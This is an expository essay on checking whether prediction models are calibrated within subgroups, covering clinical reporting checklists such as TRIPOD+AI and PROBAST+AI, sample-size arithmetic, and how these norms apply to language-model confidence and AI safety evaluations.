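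According to the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, Barda and colleagues tested the corrections on the 30% of patients they had held back. But all the patients came from the same Israeli health organisation, and the smallest group had at least 5,000 people. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) later tested a weaker requirement, that the average prediction be right in each group. They corrected models in one population and tested them in populations that differed in time and place or through migration. The average error in mean calibration was still 71.8% lower than without the correction.

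Smaller studies have to work with smaller groups. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* describes a version of the algorithm that corrects predictions to within one percentage point for any group that makes up at least 0.1% of the sample. In a sample of 100,000, such a group could have only 100 people. If its event rate were 10%, the standard error of that rate would be three percentage points, so the algorithm would often be adjusting predictions to fit chance variation.

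Researchers can use the method even without data on individual outcomes. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* adjusted a model to match published Chinese death rates by age and sex. The researchers had also planned to match the rates for people with other illnesses, but dropped this because of doubts about the data.

*Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) criticises recalibrating a model without considering why it was wrong. Its examples include several studies that adjusted the Framingham score for new populations without discussing the cause of the error. The cause matters because a low O/E ratio for a group could mean that its doctors record fewer of the events that occur. Recalibration would then build the recording error into the model.

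### How many cases each group needs

The first premise of the argument for borrowing clinical norms is that each subgroup has enough data. The precision of the O/E ratio gives a way to test it. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

SE(ln O/E) = √((1 − φ) ÷ (nφ))

where n is the number of cases in the group and φ is the outcome rate. The formula assumes independent cases and an O/E ratio close to 1. To get a 95% confidence interval, researchers multiply and divide the estimated ratio by exp(1.96 × SE). The upper limit is within 20% of the estimate if exp(1.96 × SE) is at most 1.2, which requires a standard error of no more than 0.093. Solving for n gives the number of cases that each group needs:

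| Outcome rate | Cases needed per group | Events among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 460 | 92 |
| 7% | about 1,540 | 107 |
| 1% | about 11,400 | 114 |
| 0.1% | about 115,000 | 115 |
| 10 per 100,000 | about 1.16 million | 116 |

The number of events hardly changes from row to row. For a rare outcome, the standard error is close to 1 ÷ √(number of events), so precision depends on how many events there are. The evaluator has to collect more cases to find enough of them.

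The QRISK3 study included 134 men with lupus, who had about ten events. Even if their O/E ratio were exactly 1, the confidence interval would run from about 0.55 to 1.8. The Surinamese men in the Dutch study had 300 events, so this formula gives an interval of roughly 1.7 to 2.1 around their ratio of 1.92. Kist and colleagues published a much narrower interval, 1.89 to 1.95, which seems to leave out most of the chance variation. Both intervals are well above 1, so the model clearly underestimated these men's risk.

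Some researchers want more precision than this. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of complications after ovarian cancer surgery, gives sample sizes for an interval 0.2 wide, or about 0.9 to 1.1. That takes 1,538 patients if 20% have the outcome and 18,839 if 2% do.

A calibration curve also needs more data than an O/E ratio. One rule of thumb is to have at least 200 events and 200 non-events. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, regard such rules as only a starting point and recommend a calculation for each model and setting. They simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Where the model predicted a risk below 5%, the observed risks on the curves ranged from about 0% to 30%.

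Small groups are at a disadvantage even before validation. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* includes a breast cancer model planned for 920 patients. Only about a quarter of the available patients were premenopausal, and the expected error in their predicted risk was 3.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for postmenopausal women.

In an AI evaluation where the system fails 7% of the time, 1,540 questions per group is realistic for a few large groups. Unlike a hospital, which cannot create extra patients, a developer can also write extra questions in a rare language. Drawing many answers to the same question helps much less, because those answers tend to succeed or fail together. If an evaluator draws 20 answers to each of 50 questions, and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 95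 independent ones.

The premise usually fails for rare misbehaviour. At 10 cases per 100,000 conversations, a single group needs about 1.16 million conversations. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays past conversations through an unreleased model, used about 700,000. If 2% of them were in a particular language, those 14,000 conversations would contain 1.4 cases on average. About a quarter of such samples would contain no cases, which would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 21 per 100,000.

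### Checking many groups at once

If a model is perfectly calibrated in 20 non-overlapping groups, an evaluator who checks them all still has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of a false alarm, meaning that at least one 95% interval excludes 1. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error allowance equally among the groups. This widens each interval, so the sample needed at a 7% outcome rate rises from about 1,540 to about 3,650 per group. Evaluators can limit the data they need by naming a few important groups in advance and treating any others as exploratory.

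Checking combinations of attributes requires more data. Ten languages, four age bands, six regions and two kinds of use make 480 combinations, which would need about 740,000 cases at a 7% outcome rate, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. Checking the 22 languages, age bands, regions and uses one at a time could take as few as 15,400 cases, because each case counts towards four groups, but it would miss errors like those in the example of age and sex. Overlap between groups also makes the results harder to interpret, since a failure among users in Brazil and one among users writing in Portuguese may be the same failure.

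A model can look less well calibrated for a small group than it is. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) warns that biased calibration measures are especially problematic when researchers compare groups of different sizes. Expected calibration error (ECE) is biased upward because it averages the absolute gaps between predicted and observed rates, so it counts chance differences as error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives everyone a 10% risk, its ECE will average about 0.003 in groups of 8,000 people but 0.033 in groups of 50.

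Partial pooling makes estimates for small groups less noisy by moving them towards the overall average. On the logarithmic scale, the weight on a group's own estimate is

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true values between groups. Suppose τ is 0.2 and the average O/E ratio is 1. A group of 100 people with 18 events, where the model expected 10, has a ratio of 1.8 and a standard error of 0.21. Partial pooling reduces its estimate to about 1.3. For group B in the first example, which had the same ratio but 360 events, the pooled estimate is about 1.7.

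*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) also uses a statistical model to estimate performance in small groups. On partly simulated data and on hospital readmissions, its estimates were more accurate and less variable than the alternatives. Methods like these work well if small groups resemble the rest of the population. But if the true ratio in the group of 100 is 1.8, the pooled estimate leaves out most of the error. A safety report should therefore show the group's own result, with its interval, next to the pooled one.

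### Differences between groups in language models

Researchers have found that language models can be miscalibrated for some subgroups. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compares calibration across languages. LLaMA3, an English-oriented model, was calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model built to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language, including English. An evaluator who tested only in English would have found Aya's overconfidence but missed LLaMA3's miscalibration in other languages. Developers usually calculate confidence from a model's final layer. Using earlier layers as well improved calibration in all the models tested, and one method chose the layers separately for each language.

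Calibration also varies with task difficulty. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercially available models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest tasks. A benchmark with the right mix of easy and hard questions could therefore make a model look well calibrated overall, even if it was underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones.

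Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) applied multicalibration to this problem in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. They estimated the probability that each answer from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was correct, and calibrated the estimates by topic. For computer security questions with estimates between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, which looks like almost perfect calibration.

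They then divided the answers according to the model's written reasoning. Accuracy was 50.0% when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the other 53 answers. The published percentages imply that the first group had about 34 answers, so its accuracy is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way, but the difference between the groups is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

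Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. On four question sets, this reduced the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with calibration by topic alone. Calibrating by these features alone also improved calibration within topics. The method needs labelled examples that represent the intended use, and the corrections worked best on the question set they came from.

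These studies concern a model's confidence in its answers. They do not predict how often it will behave unsafely with a given group of users, such as people writing in a language where its safeguards are weaker.

### Choosing the groups for an AI system

In the TRIPOD+AI glossary, Collins and colleagues define fairness with examples such as age, ethnicity, sex and socioeconomic status, and in item 23a of the checklist they ask for results in key subgroups. An AI developer would need to add language, region and type of use. Type of use matters because a system that acts as an agent, for example by sending emails or running code, can make mistakes that a system limited to conversation cannot. Some groups, such as children and people in a mental health crisis, deserve a check even if the group is small, because errors would do them unusual harm.

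Fedorova and colleagues call a group "externally important" if good calibration on it is a requirement in itself, as with medical questions. A group is "internally important" if including it helps find errors, as with answers that show hesitant reasoning. Developers are well placed to find internally important groups in their own data, but less suited to choosing the externally important ones alone, since they have an interest in choosing groups for which their model does well. A regulator or outside experts could name the required groups before anyone sees the results.

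A minimum sample size also determines which groups a study can check. Kist and colleagues required at least 200 events, but Moroccan men had only 81 and Turkish men 118. The researchers therefore combined both groups with British, German, Indonesian and other men into "other ethnicities", whose O/E ratio was 1.40. That ratio reveals little about Moroccan or Turkish men, just as the ratio for all Asian adults in California revealed little about Korean adults. A report should name the groups that were too small to check, so that readers do not mistake a lack of data for good calibration.

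Evaluators often do not know who belongs to a group. About 24% of the Asian adults in the Californian study had not specified their ethnicity, even though their health system had asked. An AI developer may not know a user's age, income or health, and collecting this information would create a privacy risk. Multicalibration does not solve this problem, because it protects only groups that the available data can identify.

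Language and type of task are usually visible in the conversation. A developer could use a classifier to guess other attributes, but its mistakes would mix the groups and make calibration errors look smaller. If half the people it placed in group B belonged to group A, the measured event rate for group B would be 13% instead of 18%, and the O/E ratio would be 1.3 instead of 1.8.

In the Dutch study, a trusted third party removed the patients' identities, and the researchers analysed the linked records on the statistics office's secure system. An AI developer could arrange something similar, or recruit volunteers willing to disclose their age or health. Volunteers would make the groups more accurate, but they may use the system differently from people who prefer to keep those facts private.

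## What TRIPOD+AI requires and what it leaves open

TRIPOD+AI requires authors to report their model's performance in "any key subgroups", but lets them choose the groups and the measures. A study can therefore meet every checklist item without showing whether its model is calibrated for any subgroup.

### How the checklist took shape

Collins and colleagues started with the 2015 TRIPOD checklist and added items from other reporting guidelines and from reviews of machine learning studies, for a total of 65 candidates. They then ran a Delphi survey, in which participants vote in rounds and see the group's earlier ratings before voting again. In the first round, in spring 2021, 170 people rated each item on a four-point scale from "can be omitted" to "essential for inclusion". Items that at least 70% rated desirable or essential advanced to the second round. The organisers dropped, merged or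 reworded the others.

In the second round, 58 of 59 items passed. The other item, on involving patients and the public in research, got 69%, and the organisers kept it for discussion. At an online meeting of 28 people in July 2022, participants voted on that item and 16 others that were new or reworded. The final checklist has 27 main items and 52 subitems, and 44 of the subitems apply to a study that only tests an existing model.

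Agreement among experts is good evidence of what readers need to judge a study, but weaker evidence of which populations matter. Of the 200 people who responded in the second round of the TRIPOD+AI survey, 123 came from Europe and 56 from North America, compared with three from South America and one from Africa. Three listed patient representation or engagement as a field of work, and one listed ethics.

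### Items that bear on subgroups

Twelve of the 52 subitems deal with fairness, which the 2015 checklist largely left out. The table lists the items that matter most for subgroup calibration, with an equivalent for AI evaluations:

| Item | What authors report | Equivalent for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 3b | Target population, purpose and intended users | The users, languages and tasks that the result should cover |
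| 5a | Sources of data and how representative they are | Where the test prompts came from and how they compare with real use |
| 8a | Definition of the outcome, and whether its assessment was consistent across groups | What counts as a failure, and whether graders applied the same standard in every language |
| 8b | Qualifications and demographics of those who judged the outcome | Who or what graded the answers |
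| 8c | Steps to keep the assessors blind | Whether graders could see information that might sway them, such as the forecast |
| 10 | How they chose the sample size and why it was enough | The number of prompts and why it was enough |
| 12e | Measures and plots of performance | The same, such as an O/E ratio for a forecast failure rate |
| 12f | Any recalibration, overall or for particular groups | Any adjustment of the forecast for particular languages or tasks |
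| 14 | Methods used to make the model fairer | Steps to reduce differences between groups of users |
| 16, 20c | Differences between the development and evaluation data | Differences between the data behind the forecast and the data used to check it |
| 23a | Performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups | Results with intervals for each language, type of user or task |

A supplement, the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), gives guidance on each item. Under item 5a, researchers who use synthetic data should explain why they used it and how they created it. This would apply to many AI evaluations, since evaluators often write the test prompts themselves or have a model generate them.

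The outcome items also suit AI evaluations well. If judging an outcome takes interpretation, as reading a scan does, authors should report the number of assessors, their training, and any differences in how they assessed the outcome across groups. An AI developer who followed this guidance would have to disclose, for example, if it had checked the grader's accuracy only in English.

Item 10 is less helpful, because it concerns the size of the whole study. Researchers with 100,000 patients can easily justify that total and still have only ten events in a subgroup. Under item 21, researchers report the number of participants and events in each analysis, but readers will learn how small a subgroup was only if the researchers treat it as a separate analysis.

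Items 16 and 20c help readers see why a model performed differently in new data. For item 20c, researchers compare the distributions of predictors and outcomes in the development and evaluation data, ideally in a table. But both datasets could differ from the population that will use the model. Collins and colleagues warn that subgroup results can be "biased and misleading" if the evaluation data do not represent the target population. Authors address this under item 5a, where they comment on how representative their data are, and under item 26, where they discuss limitations such as a non-representative sample.

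Authors can comply with several items by admitting that something is missing. They can state that they do not know a fact the checklist covers, or that they wrote no study protocol. These admissions are useful to critics, but because they count as compliance, a fully compliant study may still be weak.

### How a compliant report can omit subgroup calibration

Item 12e covers the choice of performance measures and gives discrimination, calibration and clinical utility as examples. Item 23a covers the results, including those for key subgroups. Neither item mentions calibration within a subgroup, so a report with one calibration plot for all patients and a c statistic for each ethnic group would satisfy both.

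A report that gives only c statistics for each subgroup could hide a serious error. In the Californian study of the PREVENT heart-risk equations, the c statistics for White and Asian adults were almost equal, but the equations underestimated risk in one group and overestimated it in the other.

The expanded checklist supports a stricter reading. Its guidance on item 12e treats discrimination and calibration, including calibration plots, as the "generally expected" minimum. Its guidance on item 23a calls for an estimate and confidence interval for every measure a paper lists under 12e, and for results in key groups such as sex and ethnicity. An editor could reasonably combine the two and insist on calibration results for each key group.

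But authors could satisfy even that editor by reporting a calibration slope for each group, which does not show whether predictions are too high or too low on average.

If a rule required a calibration plot for every subgroup, the plots for small groups would mostly show chance variation, as in Riley and colleagues' simulated studies of 100 patients. A more practical minimum would be to report an O/E ratio for each group, with its confidence interval and the number of events, and to add a plot for any group with enough events to support one.

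Letting researchers choose the groups is harder to defend. They could check ten groups, report only the three in which the model did well, and call those the key ones. If they had published a protocol in advance, readers could catch this by comparing the planned groups with the reported ones. Item 18c covers protocols, but researchers without one can comply by saying they don't have one.

### Reporting, bias, performance and release

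Collins and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They write that TRIPOD+AI "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model" and that it is not a tool for appraising quality. Other instruments serve those purposes:

| Instrument | Question | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting guideline | What did the researchers do and find? | TRIPOD+AI | A complete or incomplete report |
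| Risk-of-bias tool | Could flaws in the study have distorted its results? | PROBAST+AI | Low, high or unclear risk |
| Performance standard | Is the model accurate enough? | A calibration error of at most two percentage points in every group | Pass or fail |
| Permission to release | May people use the model? | A medical regulator's approval | Approval or refusal |

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model, which assess quality, and 18 about how they evaluated it, which assess the risk of bias, meaning systematic error in the performance estimates. A reviewer answers each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", or notes that the study gives no information. The reviewer then rates four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcomes, and analysis. One "no" does not automatically mean a high-risk rating, because the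 reviewer has to judge how much the flaw matters.

Several of the 18 evaluation questions match premises of the argument for borrowing clinical norms. Reviewers consider whether the dataset was representative, whether researchers assessed outcomes similarly for everyone, and whether the sample size was reasonable. Question 4.7 is whether the researchers appropriately evaluated performance, such as calibration. It does not mention subgroups, so a reviewer could answer "yes" for a study that checked only overall calibration.

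Moons and colleagues also distinguish bias from imprecision, which is the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. For a small subgroup, a sound study can give an estimate that is unbiased but too uncertain to use, as with the 134 men with lupus in the QRISK3 validation data.

A low risk of bias in a study also does not mean that the model it tests is good. Epic Systems, an American company, sells hospitals electronic records software and prediction models to go with it. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three studies of Epic's sepsis model, covering more than 900,000 hospital stays. They judged that none of the three had a significant risk of bias, but the combined c statistic was 0.65, which means the model ranked patients poorly.

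To apply a performance standard, someone has to decide how large an error is acceptable. Neither TRIPOD+AI nor PROBAST+AI sets a limit. A single limit would not suit every use, because an error of two percentage points matters little when the risk is 40% but a great deal when it is 1%.

Collins and colleagues suggest that regulators use TRIPOD+AI to check whether a company has submitted a complete report on software that counts as a medical device. Moons and colleagues suggest that regulators use PROBAST+AI to check the methods. Even when a report is complete and unbiased, the regulator still has to weigh the model's benefits and harms to patients before permitting its release.

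### TRIPOD-LLM

TRIPOD+AI is mainly for models that output a risk or a class. Its organisers did not consider large language models while writing it, though they think many of its principles apply to generative AI in health. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends TRIPOD+AI to studies that use language models for medical purposes such as answering patients' questions or summarising their records.

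TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of these, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the study's design and task. Researchers testing a chatbot, for example, do not have to complete the item on summarisation. The organisers used a faster Delphi process than usual and acknowledge that this may have limited the range of views. An expert panel is due to meet every three months to consider changes.

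Many of the additions deal with things that can change a language model's answers. Authors give the model's version and the date its training ended, explain how they wrote and selected prompts, and report settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. If people judged the answers, authors describe their qualifications and instructions and how often they agreed. The guideline is weaker than TRIPOD+AI on the matters that subgroup calibration depends on:

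| | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | An example of a measure (12e) | No mention |
| Results in subgroups | With confidence intervals, for any key subgroups (23a) | No specific item |
| Sample size | A justification (10) | The numbers only, for some studies that use patient data (16b, 16d) |
| Agreement between assessors | No mention | Required (7d, 8b) |
| Prompts | No mention | Required (9a, 9b) |

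Under item 17 of TRIPOD-LLM, authors report performance "according to pre-specified metrics", human evaluation or both. But the items on protocols and registration apply only to studies in healthcare settings. In other studies, readers may have no way to check whether the authors chose the metrics in advance.

TRIPOD-LLM's omission of calibration is partly understandable, because a summary of a patient's notes has no predicted probability to compare with an outcome. But the guideline also covers forecasting, and a language model that forecasts deaths in intensive care does produce such a probability. Researchers studying such a model could use both checklists, since the EQUATOR Network's catalogue entry for TRIPOD-LLM lists TRIPOD+AI as the more general guideline.

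In their discussion, Gallifant and colleagues do recognise that a model's accuracy and fairness can change between sites and over time, and they warn against "single-point estimates that proclaim universal validation". They also include fairness in the item on interpreting results, but an author could follow that item by discussing fairness in a paragraph, without reporting separate results for any group.

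### Whether checklists change practice

The best direct test of the 2015 checklist found little effect on reporting. *TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues, 2020) examined 70 articles in seven leading general medical journals. On average, articles from 2012 to 2014 reported 74% of the applicable items, and those from 2016 and 2017 reported 76%. Reporting improved for 16 items and worsened for 17. It was no better in articles that cited TRIPOD or in journals that required authors to follow it.

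Calibration was an exception. The share of articles reporting it rose from 66% to 87%, and the share with a calibration plot from 50% to 82%. The samples were small (32 earlier articles and 38 later ones), so the 95% confidence interval for the increase in plots is wide, from about 10 to 53 percentage points. TRIPOD may have contributed, but methodologists were already urging researchers to check calibration, and the later articles included more external validation studies, in which calibration is a central concern.

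Studies of individual medical fields have found similarly small changes. *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor* found that the share of items reported rose only from 43.9% in articles from 2011 to 2015 to 46.7% in those from 2016 to 2020. *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development*, which reviews models built from electronic health records between 2009 and 2019, found "little to no improvement" in the reporting that other researchers need to test a model.

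Many authors may not use the checklist. Hameed, Dwyer-Hemmings and colleagues (2025), in *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models*, found that only six of 140 articles in leading radiology journals cited TRIPOD. The median article reported 57% of the applicable items. One article included a completed checklist, but it reported only 52% of them.

Some evidence favours checklists. *Reporting Quality of Studies Developing and Validating Melanoma Prediction Models* found that studies whose authors said they had followed TRIPOD reported 75% of items, compared with 56% for the rest. But only three studies were in the first group, and authors who use a checklist may be more careful anyway.

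These percentages are also a crude measure of quality. Under the standard scoring rules, an article gets no credit for an item unless it reports every part of it. Only 2% of the radiology articles passed the item on titles, for example, because a title has to identify the type of study, the population and the outcome. Omitting one of these from the title lowers an article's score as much as omitting a calibration result.

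TRIPOD+AI is too new to judge firmly whether it improves reporting. In *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, Singh (2025) compared 214 abstracts on AI in orthopaedics from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI was published with 308 from the 18 months after. The share that gave confidence intervals or a similar measure of precision was 18.7% before and 16.6% after. No abstract in either period met all four criteria he checked. He scored only the abstracts, not the full articles, and many of the later studies were probably finished before TRIPOD+AI came out.

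Singh argues that journals should enforce the checklist and cites earlier research in which compulsory checklists improved reporting. The results from the general medical journals suggest otherwise, but a comparison within 38 articles could easily miss a moderate benefit.

Recent reviews that score studies against TRIPOD+AI still find large gaps in reporting. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation*, an October 2026 review of 13 models for chronic lung disease, found that 54.3% of items were reported on average. The 28 studies in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* reported 60% on average, and only four reported on model updating. In *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses*, a June 2026 review of 30 studies of oesophageal cancer, the median was 64.8%. Some of these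 studies may predate the checklist, so the figures are better evidence of how complete reporting is than of TRIPOD+AI's effect on it.

Sample size is a common weakness, and the first premise of the argument depends on it. None of the covid-19 studies in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* justified its sample size. Researchers who have not checked whether they have enough patients overall are unlikely to have checked for each subgroup.

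### What companies disclose about their models

Journal articles go through peer review, but model reports usually do not, so a closer medical parallel to them is the documentation a company gives its customers. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) combined 15 guidelines, including the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, into a list of 220 items and checked Epic's documents for 12 of its most widely used models against it.

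The median document contained 39% of the applicable items. All 12 documents reported the c statistic, but none gave a confidence interval or any other measure of its uncertainty. Based on the published percentages, at most two of the 12 included a calibration plot, and at most one reported results for combinations of attributes such as age and sex. Epic thoroughly described what each model was for and how doctors should use it, but disclosed much less about where the model might fail.

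Later tests suggest that customers needed that information. Epic reported a c statistic of between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, well above the 0.65 that Patel and colleagues calculated by combining outside studies. The model's c statistic at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The end-of-life model also did worse than Epic reported (0.76 instead of 0.89), while the model for detecting deterioration did about as well (0.79 and 0.80). Patel and colleagues combined only c statistics, so even this large review does not show whether the predicted risks were right.

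### How often studies report calibration by subgroup

Older studies of adherence cannot answer this question, because authors did not have to report results in key subgroups until TRIPOD+AI replaced the 2015 checklist. Newer reviews give indirect evidence. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined 45 highly cited articles on models for cardiovascular disease and covid-19. None used a fairness metric, such as a comparison of false positive rates between groups, but comparing the c statistic between groups was "somewhat common".

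Rountree and colleagues did not count calibration as a fairness metric, so some of the 45 articles may have checked it by subgroup. Other reviews score fairness as a single item, and only 16.7% of the oesophageal cancer studies considered it. In *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a May 2026 review of nine studies that used language models to read pathology reports, one study fully reported its approach to fairness and six did not report one.

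A study that never assessed calibration cannot have assessed it by subgroup. In the 2020 review of early warning scores for hospital patients, 18% of external validation articles assessed calibration, so at most 18% could have assessed it by subgroup.

Some recent studies show that checking calibration by subgroup is feasible. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) reports observed-to-expected (O/E) ratios, calibration slopes and average calibration errors by race and sex. The O/E ratio was 1.00 for Black, White, female and male patients. The average calibration error was larger for Black patients (0.015) than for the other groups (0.008 to 0.012).

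To interpret ratios like these, readers need to know which data they come from. A standard logistic regression with race and sex among its predictors always has an O/E ratio of exactly 1 for each racial group and each sex in its development data. Under item 23a of the expanded checklist, authors should indicate which data they used for each estimate.

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) tested a model that predicts death within 30 days for patients in intensive care. The study flagged any racial group with a calibration gap of more than two percentage points, a threshold the researchers had to set themselves. The gap was 2.4 points for Black patients and 3.0 points in the opposite direction for patients whose race was "other" or unknown. The researchers marked both groups for recalibration before anyone used the model.

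The test data included only 895 Black patients. If about 10% of them died, chance alone could move the observed death rate by about two percentage points either way, so the evidence of a real error in that group is weak. The researchers also did not adjust for the number of groups they checked. A second sample would show whether the model needs correcting for Black patients or recalibration would only fit it to random variation.

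## What an AI evaluation predicts

Unlike a clinical risk model, an AI evaluation may supply neither a probability nor an outcome to compare with it, and calibration is then undefined. The second premise of the argument for borrowing clinical norms, that the evaluation states a prediction, therefore has to be tested on each kind of result. Five kinds could serve as a prediction:

| Result | Unit | Prediction | Outcome | Possible subgroups |
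|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model's stated confidence | One answer | The probability that the answer is right | Whether a grader marks it right | Language, topic, difficulty |
| A benchmark score read as a success rate | One real task | The score, such as 80%, for every task | Whether the work is good enough to use | Type of task, skill of the user |
| A forecast rate of misbehaviour | One conversation after release | A rate, such as 10 per 100,000 | Whether the model misbehaves | Language, region, type of use |
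| A safety classifier's score | One message | The score, if it is meant as a probability | Whether a reviewer finds the message harmful | Language, topic |
| A verdict such as "low risk" | One model release | Often no number | Whether the harm occurs within a set period | Type of risk, developer |

### A model's confidence in its answers

Researchers can check an AI model's stated confidence in the same way they check a clinical risk model's predictions. The event is a correct answer, so an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio below 1 means that the AI model was overconfident.

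*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's predicted and actual success in research mathematics. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures that had already been solved or were faultily worded. For the other 87, the model's probabilities added up to about 54 solutions, but it found nine, an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 0.17.

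| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average prediction | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The c statistic was 0.71, so the probabilities were still useful for ranking. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could use these probabilities to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to estimate how many attempts would succeed.

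The study may overstate how overconfident the model is in general. The model chose the conjectures to which it gave the highest estimates, and those estimates tend to be too high. The nine successes were also not independent, since one argument settled three linked problems and another settled two.

AI agents have a similar fault. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. Agents were best calibrated when prompted to look for bugs in the work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents are overconfident because they tend to justify actions they have committed to. It concludes that agents' confidence scores can rank tasks but need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities. Outcomes for agents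 are also noisy. According to *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the same agent often finishes on some runs but not others, and a reliable comparison takes about five runs of each version.

Models do better on short questions. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and put them to 15 models three times each. They scored the answers with the Brier score, for which lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence gets

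0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875

The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Five models scored worse than the guesser. The guesser is perfectly calibrated, which shows that the Brier score also measures discrimination. Readers given only this score cannot tell whether a poor result came from poor calibration or poor discrimination.

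ffrench-Constant and colleagues therefore also calculated a calibration gap, the average confidence minus the accuracy, for each type of question. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident on questions about spatial reasoning and about the exact words of well-known books. It was slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place and time. Each type had only 50 questions, too few for a precise estimate, but this is a check of subgroup calibration in the clinical sense.

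Models that state the same confidence can differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its average confidence was 89%. Gemini was least accurate, at 68%, on the questions that took a single step, where a reader might have expected it to be most reliable.

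Calibration can differ greatly between languages. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, LLaMA3's expected calibration error was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in other languages. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared seven languages and found that English was the best calibrated, however they measured confidence. Probabilities taken from inside the model were the best calibrated measure, followed by agreement between repeated answers, phrases such as "probably", and finally stated percentages. A developer who checks only the internal probabilities would therefore overstate the calibration of the confidence that users see.

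### Why a hallucination rate is not a measure of calibration

Some widely quoted figures look like calibration results but are not. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, is the best-known example. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and another AI model grades the result as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

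incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed the lowest rates for two Google models, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

The test doesn't collect probabilities from the model, so there is nothing to compare with the outcomes. Even a perfectly calibrated model could have the worst possible hallucination rate. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question and says so each time. The test's net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so the model gains by answering everything. It gets 60% right and 40% wrong, and its hallucination rate is 100% because it gave a wrong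 answer, rather than declining, on every question it didn't get right.

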